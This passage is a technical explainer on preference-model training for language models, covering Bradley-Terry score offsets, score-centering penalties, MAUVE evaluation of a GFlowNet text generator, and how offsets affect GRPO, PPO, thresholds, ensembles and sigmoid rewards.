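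Suppose that the offset is right and everything else is ideal too. The score is then log(p(x)/q(x)), where p is the human distribution and q the policy that supplied the rejected texts, and p_PM is p/(p + q). If the fine-tuned language model also matches human writing exactly, so that p_LM = p, the reward simplifies to

R(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))^(1−a).

The denominator is larger for texts that are common in the two sources combined, so the reward favours rarer texts more than human writers do. In the earlier two-text example, with p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the policy would produce A with probability 0.75, compared with 0.80 for human writers. The policy falls slightly short of the human distribution instead of overshooting it, as it would with a raw score and a small KL weight.

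### Training the preference model

The preference model is another GPT-2, and Xue and colleagues fine-tune all its parameters. The preferred texts are human references from the training set, and the rejected texts are the policy's own continuations. The loss is a Bradley-Terry term plus a coefficient λ times the squared sum of the two scores, which is the centering penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues had proposed.

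The Bradley-Terry term includes an optional constant k, which the paper calls a margin. It replaces −log σ(m) with −log σ(m − k), where m is still the difference between the two scores. With k = 1, a pair with m = 1 has a gradient weight of 0.5 instead of 0.269, so training pushes the scores apart for longer. The score is also no longer the log density ratio. In the two-text example, the ideal difference between A and B grows from 1.39 to 2.15. The appendix gives no values for k or λ, so readers can't tell whether the team used the margin or how strong the centering was.

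According to the main text, the rejected texts come from the policy network, which could mean the policy at any stage of training. The appendix specifies the initial policy. The training procedure in the appendix has no step that retrains the preference model on later samples, so the model appears to be frozen. If the policy's early attempts have an obvious fault that later disappears, the score may be a poor guide to which of the later texts is better.

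### What MAUVE measures

The main measure of success is MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed it to detect two kinds of error. A generator may produce text that people would rarely write, such as endless repetition, or it may fail to produce the full variety of what people do write.

The computation starts by turning every text into a vector with a language model, GPT-2 Large by default. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups, 500 by default, and the share of texts in each group gives one histogram P for human text and another, Q, for generated text. KL divergence could compare the two directly, but it becomes infinite when one histogram has an empty group that the other fills. MAUVE therefore compares each histogram with a mixture of both,

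M = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

where λ is now the mixing weight, and plots the points

(e^(−c·KL(Q‖M)), e^(−c·KL(P‖M)))

for all λ between 0 and 1. The MAUVE value is the area under the resulting curve. It reaches 1 only if the histograms are identical. The constant c, usually 5, spreads the values out.

With two groups, P = (0.8, 0.2) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), an equal mixture is (0.65, 0.35). The divergences from the mixture are 0.047 for Q and 0.054 for P, which gives the point (0.79, 0.76). Identical histograms would give (1, 1).

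Pillutla and colleagues checked MAUVE against the judgments of crowd workers, who compared continuations from humans and from eight combinations of model and sampling method. They used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the workers' choices into a ranking. MAUVE's rank correlation with this ranking was 0.95 for how human-like the texts were, 0.86 for how sensible and 0.81 for how interesting. Its correlation with how easily a trained classifier could tell generated texts from human ones was 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories.

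MAUVE measures how close generated text is to human text, so it is a natural test of whether a reward based on human likeness has moved the policy towards human text as intended. It is weak evidence of quality, however, because origin labels also train the preference model to distinguish human text from generated text. A policy that learns to score well under that model should therefore gain on MAUVE almost by design.

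### Results

Xue and colleagues trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and generated continuations of openings about 32 tokens long. The results below use nucleus sampling, which at each step draws from the most likely options that together make up 95% of the probability. MAUVE ranges from 0 to 100. Diversity measures how little a text repeats itself. It is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are not repeats. A text with 5%, 2% and 1% repeats scores 0.95 · 0.98 · 0.99, or 92.2 out of 100.

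| Version | Wikipedia: MAUVE | Wikipedia: diversity | Legal text: MAUVE | Legal text: diversity | Larger document store: MAUVE | Larger document store: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 31.65 | 92.48 | 32.17 | 93.00 | 33.79 | 92.51 |
| No preference model | 28.25 | 89.91 | 30.49 | 92.53 | 29.81 | 91.42 |
| No language-model term | 29.09 | 92.77 | 29.79 | 94.72 | 29.53 | 92.46 |
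| Tokens only, no spans | 29.61 | 65.72 | 28.62 | 81.44 | – | – |

Removing the preference model lowers MAUVE by 3.4 points on Wikipedia, more than removing the language-model term does. On legal text, removing the preference model lowers it by 1.7 points and removing the language-model term lowers it by 2.4. The table gives no error ranges, so the differences between the two losses may not mean much. Both terms help in all three settings, though, and that consistency is better evidence of their usefulness than any single gap.

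Without the language-model term, diversity is slightly higher than in the full system on Wikipedia and legal text. Xue and colleagues suggest that the preference model favours varied text because human writing is more varied. There is another possible reason in the idealised formula. With a = 0, the reward becomes p/(p + q), which depends only on how much more often people write a text than the policy does, not on how common the text is.

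An ordinary GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same articles reaches a MAUVE of 23.43. The tokens-only GFlowNet, trained with the same two-part reward, reaches 29.61, so about three quarters of the full system's gain does not depend on spans. Adding spans raises MAUVE by another 2 points and restores much of the diversity that the tokens-only version lost. The full system's diversity is still slightly lower than the ordinary GPT-2's (92.48 versus 93.22), so sampling in proportion to a reward did not make these texts less repetitive.

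In the legal test, the policy had trained only on Wikipedia and took its spans from legal documents. It scored 7 points above a GPT-2 that had also trained on legal text. Switching to a larger store of Wikipedia documents, again without retraining, raised MAUVE on the Wikipedia test from 31.65 to 33.79.

The team also had GPT-4 rate pairs of continuations for fluency, coherence, informativeness and grammar, and averaged over both orders of presentation because order affects its ratings. GPT-4 preferred the full system to the fine-tuned GPT-2 in 53% of Wikipedia comparisons and preferred the GPT-2 in 28%, with the rest neutral. On legal text the split was 56% to 21%. The full system also beat the tokens-only GFlowNet, by 55% to 16% on Wikipedia and 49% to 27% on legal text. These judgements are less closely tied to the reward than MAUVE is, and they suggest that the system as a whole writes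 better text than the baselines. They don't test the preference model, because the tokens-only version uses the same reward and GPT-4 did not judge the versions with one reward term removed. The evidence for the preference model comes from the MAUVE and diversity results.

No people judged the texts, and the models are small by current standards. MAUVE scores kept rising as the team moved the policy from GPT-2 to larger versions, up to GPT-2 XL. However, the best accuracy on four-option questions from the US medical licensing exam was 25.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since extended GFlowNet-style training to large reasoning models.

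The experiments also do not isolate the effect of score centering. The version without a preference model drops the Bradley-Terry term, the constant k and the centering penalty together, and no version keeps the preference model while setting λ to zero. The 3.4-point loss therefore estimates the contribution of the whole preference model, including any effect of centering.

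## Which parts of the score does the loss leave undetermined, and when does that matter?

One preference model might score two summaries of the same post 1.2 and 0.2, while another scores them 101.2 and 100.2. Both models predict that the first summary wins with probability 0.731, so they have the same Bradley-Terry loss on this pair. Best-of-n selection would pick the same summary with either model. The span-copying generator passes the score through a sigmoid, so it would rate the first summary higher using the first model's scores but rate both summaries equally using the second's.

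### The offset

Take any score s and add a number C(x) that may depend on the prompt but not on the text:

s′(x, y) = s(x, y) + C(x).

For any pair of texts for that prompt, the new margin is

s′(x, y⁺) − s′(x, y⁻) = s(x, y⁺) + C(x) − s(x, y⁻) − C(x) = s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) = m.

Adding to the score a term C(x) that depends only on the prompt does not change the margin m between two texts for that prompt, so the win probability σ(m), the loss and the accuracy on held-out pairs stay the same. Collecting more comparisons between texts for the same prompt does not help determine C(x), because it cancels in each one.

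The offset is also the only thing that complete knowledge of the win probabilities would leave open. Suppose s and s′ give the same win probability for every pair. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so they also give the same margins. Fix one text y₀ for the prompt. Then, for every other text y,

s′(x, y) − s(x, y) = s′(x, y₀) − s(x, y₀).

The right-hand side doesn't involve y, so it is a constant C(x). Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat all scores that differ by a function of the prompt as one equivalence class. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that the offset can also differ between users if the preference model takes the user as an input.

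A trained network still gives the scores for each prompt some overall level. Part of that level is the last layer's constant b, which is the same for all prompts. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero, which corrects such a constant but leaves any differences in level between prompts.

Score differences between prompts can be large. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored a public dataset with three preference models trained on pairs. Differences between prompts, rather than between responses to the same prompt, accounted for 45% to 64% of the variance in the scores. They accounted for about zero percent of the variance in human helpfulness ratings of the same responses.

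The levels still carry some information about quality. In an older dataset, people rated the responses to some prompts higher overall. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores across all prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score on separately generated responses. The subtraction lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The levels are probably informative because the network learns features, such as accuracy, that separate good texts from bad ones within a prompt, and applies them to all prompts. A prompt with mostly accurate answers then gets a high level, although the loss does not require this.

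### Offset and scale

The loss determines the scale of the margins as long as the labels contain some disagreement. In the earlier case of a 70% preference, the average loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the margin is 0.85. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the loss, but doubling them raises the margin to 1.69, the predicted win rate to 0.84 and the average loss to 0.677.

The exception is a separable set of pairs, meaning that some score ranks every pair correctly. Developers can create such a set unintentionally. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets in which the preferred text is always the highest-reward sample out of N and the rejected text is another sample from the same group. It shows that the reversed label then has probability zero, which leaves only the term −log σ(m) in the loss. Increasing the margin m always reduces that term, just as it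 does when human texts and policy samples never overlap.

Writers often use the phrase "stable reward scale" without distinguishing offset from scale. A model's scores can average zero for every prompt while its margins keep growing. A penalty on the sum of the scores doesn't prevent this, because 50 and −50 sum to zero just as 1 and −1 do. Another model can have modest, well-fitted margins while its average score jumps from +10 for one prompt to −10 for the next. The first model needs something that limits its margins, such as early stopping or label smoothing, and the second needs something that fixes its offset.

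Some systems remove both the level and the scale of the scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a coding agent that compares its own attempts at a task in pairs. The system fits Bradley-Terry scores to these comparisons, then subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation within each group of attempts before using them as rewards. The scores describe relative preferences within a task, so their raw level and scale mean little in another task.

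### Which uses depend on the offset

The offset is harmless when developers use only the differences between one model's scores for the same prompt. It matters when they compare scores across prompts or models, compare scores with a fixed number, or apply a non-linear function to them. The table compares the effects of offset and scale.

| Use of the score | Adding C(x) to all scores for a prompt | Doubling all of a model's scores |
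|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No change | No change |
| KL-penalised optimum | No change | Same as halving β |
| GRPO advantages | No change | No change |
| Policy gradient without a baseline | Same average update, different variance | Updates twice as large |
| PPO with a value function | Same optimum, but the value function must learn C(x) | Same as halving β |
| Mean of several models | No change in score differences | Gives that model more weight |
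| Minimum or median of several models | Can change which model decides | Can change which model decides |
| One threshold for all prompts | Changes which texts pass | Changes which texts pass, unless the threshold is zero |
| Fixed reward for failed texts | Can turn a penalty into a bonus | Changes the relative size of the penalty |
| Raw score times another reward | Can reverse the ranking | Ranking unchanged |
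| Sigmoid of the score | Changes the reward ratios | Changes the reward ratios |

The offset has no effect in the first three rows. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest score, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order. In the KL-penalised optimum, dividing by Z(x) removes the offset. A high offset on one prompt can't shift the policy towards that prompt either, because the policy doesn't determine which prompts it receives. In GRPO, the offset changes each reward and the group mean by the same amount and doesn't change the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

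GRPO removes only a shift that all samples share. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a preference model that favours a warm tone when the prompt names one demographic group and a direct list when it names another. That preference changes the score differences between samples, so standardisation does not remove it and it affects the policy.

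### Variance and the value function

The simplest policy gradient multiplies the reward of each sampled text by the gradient of its log-probability:

gradient = average of r(x, y) · ∇log p(y|x) over policy samples.

Adding C(x) to the reward adds C(x) times the average of ∇log p(y|x). That average is zero:

Σ p(y|x) · ∇log p(y|x) = Σ ∇p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. With unlimited samples, the offset would therefore have no effect on the update.

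Adding a constant to every reward can have a large effect on the policy gradient estimate when there are few samples. In a simple example, two equally likely texts have rewards 1.2 and 0.2, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the first text. The derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first text and −0.5 for the second. A single sample therefore gives a gradient estimate of either 0.6 or −0.1, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.35. After adding 10 to both rewards, the estimate is either 5.6 or −5.1. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.35, so reaching the same precision takes about 230 times as many samples.

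Subtracting a baseline from the reward solves the problem, but the baseline has to depend on the prompt. In the example, subtracting the mean reward makes the estimate 0.25 for both texts, with no variance. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the moving average of all rewards seen in training as a strong choice that needs no extra parameters. But if one prompt has an offset of +10 and another has −10, that average is near zero, so subtracting it leaves both offsets in place.

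*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) surveys methods that use a separate baseline for each prompt. Besides GRPO, these include REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean score of the other samples, and ReMax, which subtracts the score of the text the policy writes when it always picks the most likely token. Each baseline contains the same C(x) as the sample's own score, so C(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier teams subtracted the score of a human reference for the prompt, which also cancels C(x).

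PPO has to learn its baseline. Suppose the value function starts by predicting 0 and the two texts score 11.2 and 10.2. Both advantages are large and positive, even though the second text is worse than average, so the update depends mostly on which text was sampled. Once the value function predicts 10.7, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. If C(x) varies between prompts, the value function must learn to predict it from the prompt. Normalising the advantages over a batch removes their common level but not the differences between prompts.

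*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that two scores with identical preferences, differing only by a prompt-dependent offset C(x), can lead PPO to different updates from the same starting point. The updates agree only if the value function shifts by the same C(x). The paper's alternative, P3O, draws two samples per prompt and bases the update on the difference between their scores, which cancels the offset. GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57% of comparisons on a dialogue task. P3O also drops the value function and treats the whole text as a single action, so the comparison does not measure how much of PPO's disadvantage came from the offset.

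### Comparing scores across prompts

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts. The preferred and rejected texts score 101 and 100 for the first prompt, and 1 and 0 for the second. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 would accept both texts for the first prompt and neither for the second. Xu and colleagues need a threshold because they want to label single responses as good or bad without a comparison.

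A threshold can also save computation in best-of-n by ending the sampling once a text is good enough. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) sets a separate bar κ for each prompt, at the 99th percentile of that prompt's own rewards. The acceptance rule uses the Bradley-Terry probability that a sample with reward v beats the bar,

e^v / (e^v + e^κ) = σ(v − κ),

and the offset cancels because it is in both v and κ. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) instead treats zero as the line between acceptable and unacceptable texts for every prompt. It raises the threshold as the number of samples grows, since the highest of many scores is more likely to clear the line by luck, but never lets it fall below zero. That works only if training has fixed where zero lies, which the Bradley-Terry loss alone does not do.

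A shared threshold can keep a different proportion of responses on new data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in half of one dataset. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of a newer dataset for five of the six models. The newer dataset's responses came from different sources, so some of the increase may reflect better responses rather than different offsets. Without labels, a developer cannot tell these two explanations for a higher pass rate apart.

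Average scores have the same problem. If two policies answer the same prompts, the offsets cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Otherwise, the policy whose prompts have higher offsets gains an advantage. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski assigned five policies to different mixes of prompts in 20 ways. The ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 cases, depending on the preference model.

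Demir and colleagues encountered this problem when trying to make a policy answer equally well whichever race or gender the prompt mentions. Equalising the average rewards for two versions of a prompt would partly equalise their offsets. To avoid this, they swap the demographic words in one set of answers and score both sets under the same version of the prompt.

### Fixed rewards and products

Developers sometimes give failed texts a fixed reward, such as −1 for any text without an end marker. If two finished texts score 1.2 and 0.2, adding an offset of −5 to every score lowers them to −3.8 and −4.8, so −1 becomes the highest reward and the policy learns not to finish. With an offset of +5, the penalty still discourages unfinished texts, but the gap between finished and unfinished texts grows from about 2 to about 7. In a GRPO group that contains all three texts, the difference between the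 two finished ones then affects the update much less. Subtracting a fixed amount from a failed text's own score avoids both problems, because that score already contains the offset.

Adding a constant to every score can change which output ranks highest if the score is multiplied by another reward, but not if the two are added. Suppose a developer multiplies the score by the fraction of a summary's facts that a checker confirms. Summary A scores 1 with 90% of its facts confirmed, and summary B scores 2 with 50% confirmed. The products are 0.9 and 1.0, so B ranks higher. After adding 5 to both scores, the products are 5.4 and 3.5, so A ranks higher. The ranking changes because the offset adds 5 times the confirmed fraction to each product, and that fraction differs between the summaries. If the developer used e^s instead of the score s, the offset would multiply both products by e⁵ and leave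 their ranking unchanged.

### Ensembles

Preference models trained on the same data often make different errors, so a developer can train several and use the lowest score that any of them gives. A text then gets a high reward only if all the models rate it highly. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum and the median are meaningless if the models have different offsets, which is why they introduced their centering penalty.

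In the table below, the second model gives text A a low score. The last two columns show the effect of adding an offset of +10 to this model's scores.

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | Model 2 plus 10 | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 0.5 |

Without the offset, B has the higher minimum because the second model gives A a low score. With the offset, the minimum always comes from the first model, so A wins. The ensemble then gives the same result as the first model alone but takes twice the compute. If the offsets vary between prompts, the minimum may come from the first model on some prompts and the second on others.

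The median fails in a similar way. If three models have offsets of −10, 0 and +10, and their scores otherwise differ by less than 10, the median is always the score from the model with offset 0. Averaging the scores avoids the problem, because the offsets then add the same amount to every text for a prompt. Another cautious rule, the mean minus the standard deviation, has the same problem as the median. With two models, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so the rule gives the lower score.

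Pointwise models, such as factuality classifiers, are exempt because their scores have no free offset.

### The sigmoid

The generator of Xue and colleagues samples texts in proportion to a reward that contains σ(s). For two texts with scores s₁ and s₂ and an offset C, the ratio of the sigmoids is

σ(s₁ + C) / σ(s₂ + C) = (1 + e^(−s₂ − C)) / (1 + e^(−s₁ − C)).

Scores of +1 and −1 give a margin of 2 and a predicted win rate of 0.88. Adding the same offset to both scores leaves these values unchanged but strongly affects the reward ratio. The last column shows the effect on the full reward when the preference model has a weight of 0.5 and the two texts are equally likely under the language model.

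| Offset | Scores | Sigmoids | Ratio | Ratio of full rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6 and 4 | 0.998 and 0.982 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 2.72 | 1.65 |
| −5 | −4 and −6 | 0.0180 and 0.0025 | 7.27 | 2.70 |

As the offset rises, the ratio approaches 1, and the policy's preferences among texts come almost entirely from the language-model term. As the offset falls, the ratio approaches e², or 7.39, because σ(s) is close to e^s for very negative scores. The reward then behaves like the exponential of the raw score and no longer flattens out at high scores, which had kept them from dominating. If the offset differs between prompts, the preference model strongly affects the policy for some prompts and has almost no effect for others.

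Standardising the rewards afterwards, as GRPO does, only partly fixes this. Three samples with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get sigmoids of 0.881, 0.5 and 0.119, and advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding 5 to every score changes the advantages to 0.84, 0.56 and −1.41. Standardising restores the scale of the rewards, but the offset still shrinks the gap between the best two samples from 1.22 to 0.28.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, explain that any non-linear function of the score has this weakness. They subtract the score of a reference text for the same prompt first, and use

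reward = log σ(s(x, y) − s(x, y_ref)).

The offset cancels inside the sigmoid, which then gives the probability that the text is preferred to the reference. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". No stock answer was suitable for helpfulness, so Wang and colleagues drew 64 samples from the starting policy for each prompt and used an estimate of their 85th-percentile score.

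If each reward is the log-probability that a text beats the reference, adding the rewards from two preference models is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a text does well only if it is good in both respects. Suppose text A beats the reference 90% of the time on harmlessness and 90% on helpfulness, while text B does so 45% and 99% of the time. The raw scores add to the same total for both texts, but the probabilities multiply to 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, a ratio of 1.8.

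If 5 were added to every harmlessness score and no reference score were subtracted to cancel it, the first factor would be 0.999 for A and 0.992 for B. The products would be 0.90 and 0.98, so the reward would favour B, even though B loses to a stock refusal on harmlessness more than half the time.

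## How does the score-centering penalty work?

Score centering adds a penalty for each pair during training, so it can adjust both the overall score level and the differences in level between prompts. Subtracting one constant from every score after training, as the InstructGPT team did, leaves those differences unchanged. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) had already used this subtraction. It made rewards slightly easier to compare between runs, and the researchers expected little other benefit.

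*Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses "score centering" for an unrelated method, which corrects for training on samples from an outdated policy. "Score" there means the gradient of a policy's log-probability.

### The formula and its sign

Eisenstein and colleagues square the sum of the two scores and multiply it by a small coefficient η. For one pair, the loss becomes

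L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻) + η · (s⁺ + s⁻)²,

where s⁺ is the score of the preferred text and s⁻ the score of the rejected one. Eisenstein and colleagues set η to 0.01 on both of their preference datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries.

The penalty was meant to remove the differences in offset between the five models of an ensemble. Suppose one model scores a pair of responses 1.2 and 0.2, and another scores the same pair 101.2 and 100.2. The margin is 1 in both models, so shifting each model's scores to sum to zero gives 0.5 and −0.5 in both.

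This relies on the models training on the same pairs. Suppose three texts for one prompt, A, B and C, should have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A model trained only on A and B will score B at −0.5, while a model trained only on B and C will score it at +0.5. Both models have the right margins and centered pairs, yet their scores for B differ by one point.

The printed formula has a sign error. Eisenstein and colleagues write their objective as a log-likelihood, which training maximises, plus η times the squared sum of the two scores. As written, the formula would reward sums far from zero. With η = 0.01, adding 100 to both scores of the pair 1.2 and 0.2 would leave the likelihood unchanged but raise the objective by about 406, and larger additions would raise it without limit. The accompanying text describes pulling the sum towards zero, so the intended sign is a minus, or equivalently a plus in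 a loss that training minimises.

### The effect on a single pair

Write S for the sum s⁺ + s⁻ and m for the margin. The derivative of ηS² with respect to either score is 2ηS, so

dL/ds⁺ = −(1 − σ(m)) + 2ηS

dL/ds⁻ = +(1 − σ(m)) + 2ηS.

The Bradley-Terry term pushes the two scores apart. The penalty moves both in the same direction by the same amount, down if their sum is positive and up if it is negative.

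With scores of 1.2 and 0.2 and η = 0.01, the Bradley-Terry weight is 0.269 and the penalty's gradient is 0.028. If we could adjust the scores directly, a step of size 0.1 would move them to 1.224 and 0.170. The margin would grow to 1.054, as it would without the penalty, and the sum would fall from 1.4 to 1.394. The same small coefficient has a much stronger effect when both scores share a large offset. With scores of 101.2 and 100.2, the penalty's gradient is 4.03, about 15 times the Bradley-Terry weight.

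The separation is easier to see if we describe the pair by its midpoint μ and its margin m, so that s⁺ = μ + m/2 and s⁻ = μ − m/2. The loss is then

L = log(1 + e^−m) + 4ημ².

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the margin between the two scores, while the centering penalty depends only on their midpoint μ. The combined loss therefore has its minimum at μ = 0 for any positive penalty weight η. For an isolated pair, the size of η affects only how quickly training moves the midpoint to 0.

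The centering penalty is zero for scores of t and −t, whatever the value of t, because they sum to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss falls from 0.127 at t = 1 to 0.00005 at t = 5, so training still favours the larger margin. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports scores moving apart in this way in models that learn from graded preferences, with thresholds separating the grades. Without regularisation, the scores of preferred texts kept rising and those of rejected texts kept falling. A penalty on the sum of the scores would have done little to prevent this. Regularisation that stopped the thresholds from growing held the training scores at roughly 0 to 2 for preferred texts and −2 to −4 for rejected ones.

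Limiting the margins does not determine the offset either. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) analyses a method that adds a fraction of a win and a fraction of a loss to every matchup. This shrinks the score differences between competitors, much as label smoothing does. But the offset cancels in the added games as it does in the real ones, so the model still needs a separate centering constraint.

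### Shared parameters

A real preference model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so the penalty can change margins indirectly. Xu and colleagues make this point about their own version of the penalty.

The constant b in the last layer is the easiest parameter to change. Its gradient is 4ηS for each pair and comes entirely from the penalty, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on b. Once b has brought the average of the sum S to zero, S still differs between prompts, and the model can reduce those differences only by changing how it uses the features of the texts.

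Suppose the score can use two features of a text, the number of correct facts and whether it has a clear opening sentence. For one prompt, the preferred text has 3 correct facts and the rejected text has 2. For another, the preferred text has 9 and the rejected text has 8. In both pairs, only the preferred text has a clear opening sentence.

| Feature used | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Bradley-Terry loss | Penalty with the best b, η = 0.01 |
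|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 3 and 2 | 9 and 8 | 0.313 | 0.36 |
| Clear opening | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.313 | 0 |

Both features give margins of 1 and the same Bradley-Terry loss. Counting facts gives sums of 5 and 17, and the best constant still leaves −6 and +6, so the penalty shifts weight from facts to openings. In general, as Xu and colleagues show for a linear score, centering penalises sensitivity to whatever the two texts of a pair have in common. This helps if they share something irrelevant, such as the topic, but if they share a level of accuracy, the model loses some information about quality. The loss that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw when they subtracted each prompt's average score may be the same one.

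Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to keep the coefficient small. They assume that the features follow Gaussian distributions and that the pair midpoints average zero. Adding a weak penalty then improves the accuracy of judging single texts against a threshold of zero in proportion to the coefficient, while the Bradley-Terry loss rises only with the coefficient's square. Doubling a weak penalty would thus double the accuracy gain but quadruple the increase in loss. The result requires the penalty to change the relative weights of the features, since shrinking all the weights equally doesn't affect which texts score above zero.

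### One reference with several samples

Origin-labelled training often pairs one human reference with several policy samples for the same prompt. The penalty then affects the spread of the samples' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the effect follows from expanding the square in the penalty.

Let r be the reference's score and s₁ to s_K the scores of K samples, with mean s̄. Each sum r + sᵢ equals (r + s̄) + (sᵢ − s̄). When we square it and average over the samples, the cross term vanishes because the deviations sᵢ − s̄ add up to zero. What remains is

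average of (r + sᵢ)² = (r + s̄)² + variance of the sample scores.

If a reference scores 2 and three samples score −1, −2 and −3, adding the reference score to each sample score gives 1, 0 and −1, so the average squared sum is 2/3. The mean sample score is −2, the opposite of the reference score, so all of the 2/3 comes from the variance of the sample scores. With this reference score, the penalty would be zero only if all three samples scored −2.

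The next table shows how hard each term pushes the samples for η = 0.01, looking at each pair separately.

| Sample score | Margin | Bradley-Terry push | Centering push | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0.047 down | 0.020 down | 0.067 down |
| −2 | 4 | 0.018 down | none | 0.018 down |
| −3 | 5 | 0.007 down | 0.020 up | 0.013 up |

The Bradley-Terry term already narrows the spread because it pushes the highest-scoring sample down hardest. But its effect shrinks quickly as the margins grow, while the centering penalty's push stays proportional to the distance from −2. For the lowest-scoring sample, the penalty outweighs the Bradley-Terry term even at this small coefficient, so the score rises.

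If a model could set every training score freely, it would give all the samples the same score, −r, and r would grow without limit. Label smoothing also makes the sample scores equal, but with a finite margin.

Real networks can't set scores freely, and new samples will still differ in score. If the penalty shrinks all gaps by the same factor, best-of-n selects the same samples and GRPO restores the scale. But the penalty may also remove real differences in quality along with the noise, since origin labels do little to preserve them when the two sources don't overlap.

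The same algebra covers random pairs. If the reference and the sample are independent draws for one prompt, the average squared sum is

(mean reference score + mean sample score)² + variance of reference scores + variance of sample scores.

The penalty does not depend on the gap between the two group means, so centering on origin-labelled pairs discourages differences within each group without limiting the difference between the groups.

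### Chains and rankings

With judged pairs, the same text can win one comparison and lose another. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C. The penalty is zero on both pairs only if A's score is the negative of B's and B's is the negative of C's, which makes the scores of A and C equal. But A must score above C to match the preferences, so the penalty conflicts with the preference term of the loss.

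We can work out the compromise. If the two margins are d₁ and d₂, the best offset leaves sums of (d₁ + d₂)/2 and −(d₁ + d₂)/2, and the penalty over both pairs is

η · (d₁ + d₂)² / 2.

In a chain, then, the penalty does limit the margins, because it acts on the gap between A and C. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the Bradley-Terry loss alone would widen both margins forever. With the penalty, each margin d settles where

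1 − σ(d) = 2ηd.

For η = 0.01 this gives a margin of about 2.8, with scores of 2.8, 0 and −2.8 and a predicted win rate of 94%. For η = 0.1 the margin is only 1.2, and the model predicts that A beats B 76% of the time, although A has won every comparison.

Rankings make the effect more general. If people rank n texts for one prompt and training uses every pair, as for InstructGPT, expanding the squares gives

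sum over all pairs of (sᵢ + sⱼ)² = (n − 2) · (sum of sᵢ²) + (sum of sᵢ)².

For n = 2, the first term disappears and the penalty depends only on the midpoint of the two scores. For n = 4, scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 average zero, yet the total is 2 · 20 + 0 = 40. With longer rankings, the penalty increasingly resembles a direct penalty on the size of every score. Even if centering keeps scores moderate on ranked data, it may not do so when one reference is paired with one sample, because scores of t and −t incur no penalty.

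### Centering and calibration

In the earlier threshold example, the responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the responses to the other score 1 and 0. Centering changes both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5, so a single threshold of zero works for both prompts.

Xu and colleagues prove a more general bound. They compare the preferred text of one random pair with the rejected text of another, for the same user, and apply the usual logistic loss. The score difference equals the average of the two margins plus the difference between the two midpoints. The resulting loss is at most

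Bradley-Terry loss + (variance of the midpoints) / 4.

Bringing every midpoint to zero removes the extra term.

Comparable scores are still not calibrated probabilities. If scores for origin-labelled pairs were calibrated, a score of zero would mean that a text is equally likely to come from a human or from the policy. The ideal pairwise score is s(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)) + c, where p is the human distribution, q is the policy, and c is a constant. Centering determines where zero falls by setting c. None of the papers above derives c, but the averages from the random-pair formula are enough to find it.

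The average score of human references is KL(p‖q) + c, by the definition of KL divergence. The average score of policy samples is −KL(q‖p) + c. A very weak penalty leaves the score differences as they are and chooses only the offset. The offset doesn't affect the variances, so the penalty is lowest when the two averages add up to zero:

c = (KL(q‖p) − KL(p‖q)) / 2.

Centering usually doesn't produce the c = 0 that calibration requires, because KL divergence is not symmetric. In the earlier example with p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p‖q) is 0.193 and KL(q‖p) is 0.223, so c is only 0.015. If humans instead write text A 99% of the time while the policy still writes A and B equally often, KL(p‖q) is 0.637, KL(q‖p) is 1.614, and c is 0.489.

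| Text | Ideal score with c = 0 | Centred score | True probability of human origin | Sigmoid of centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
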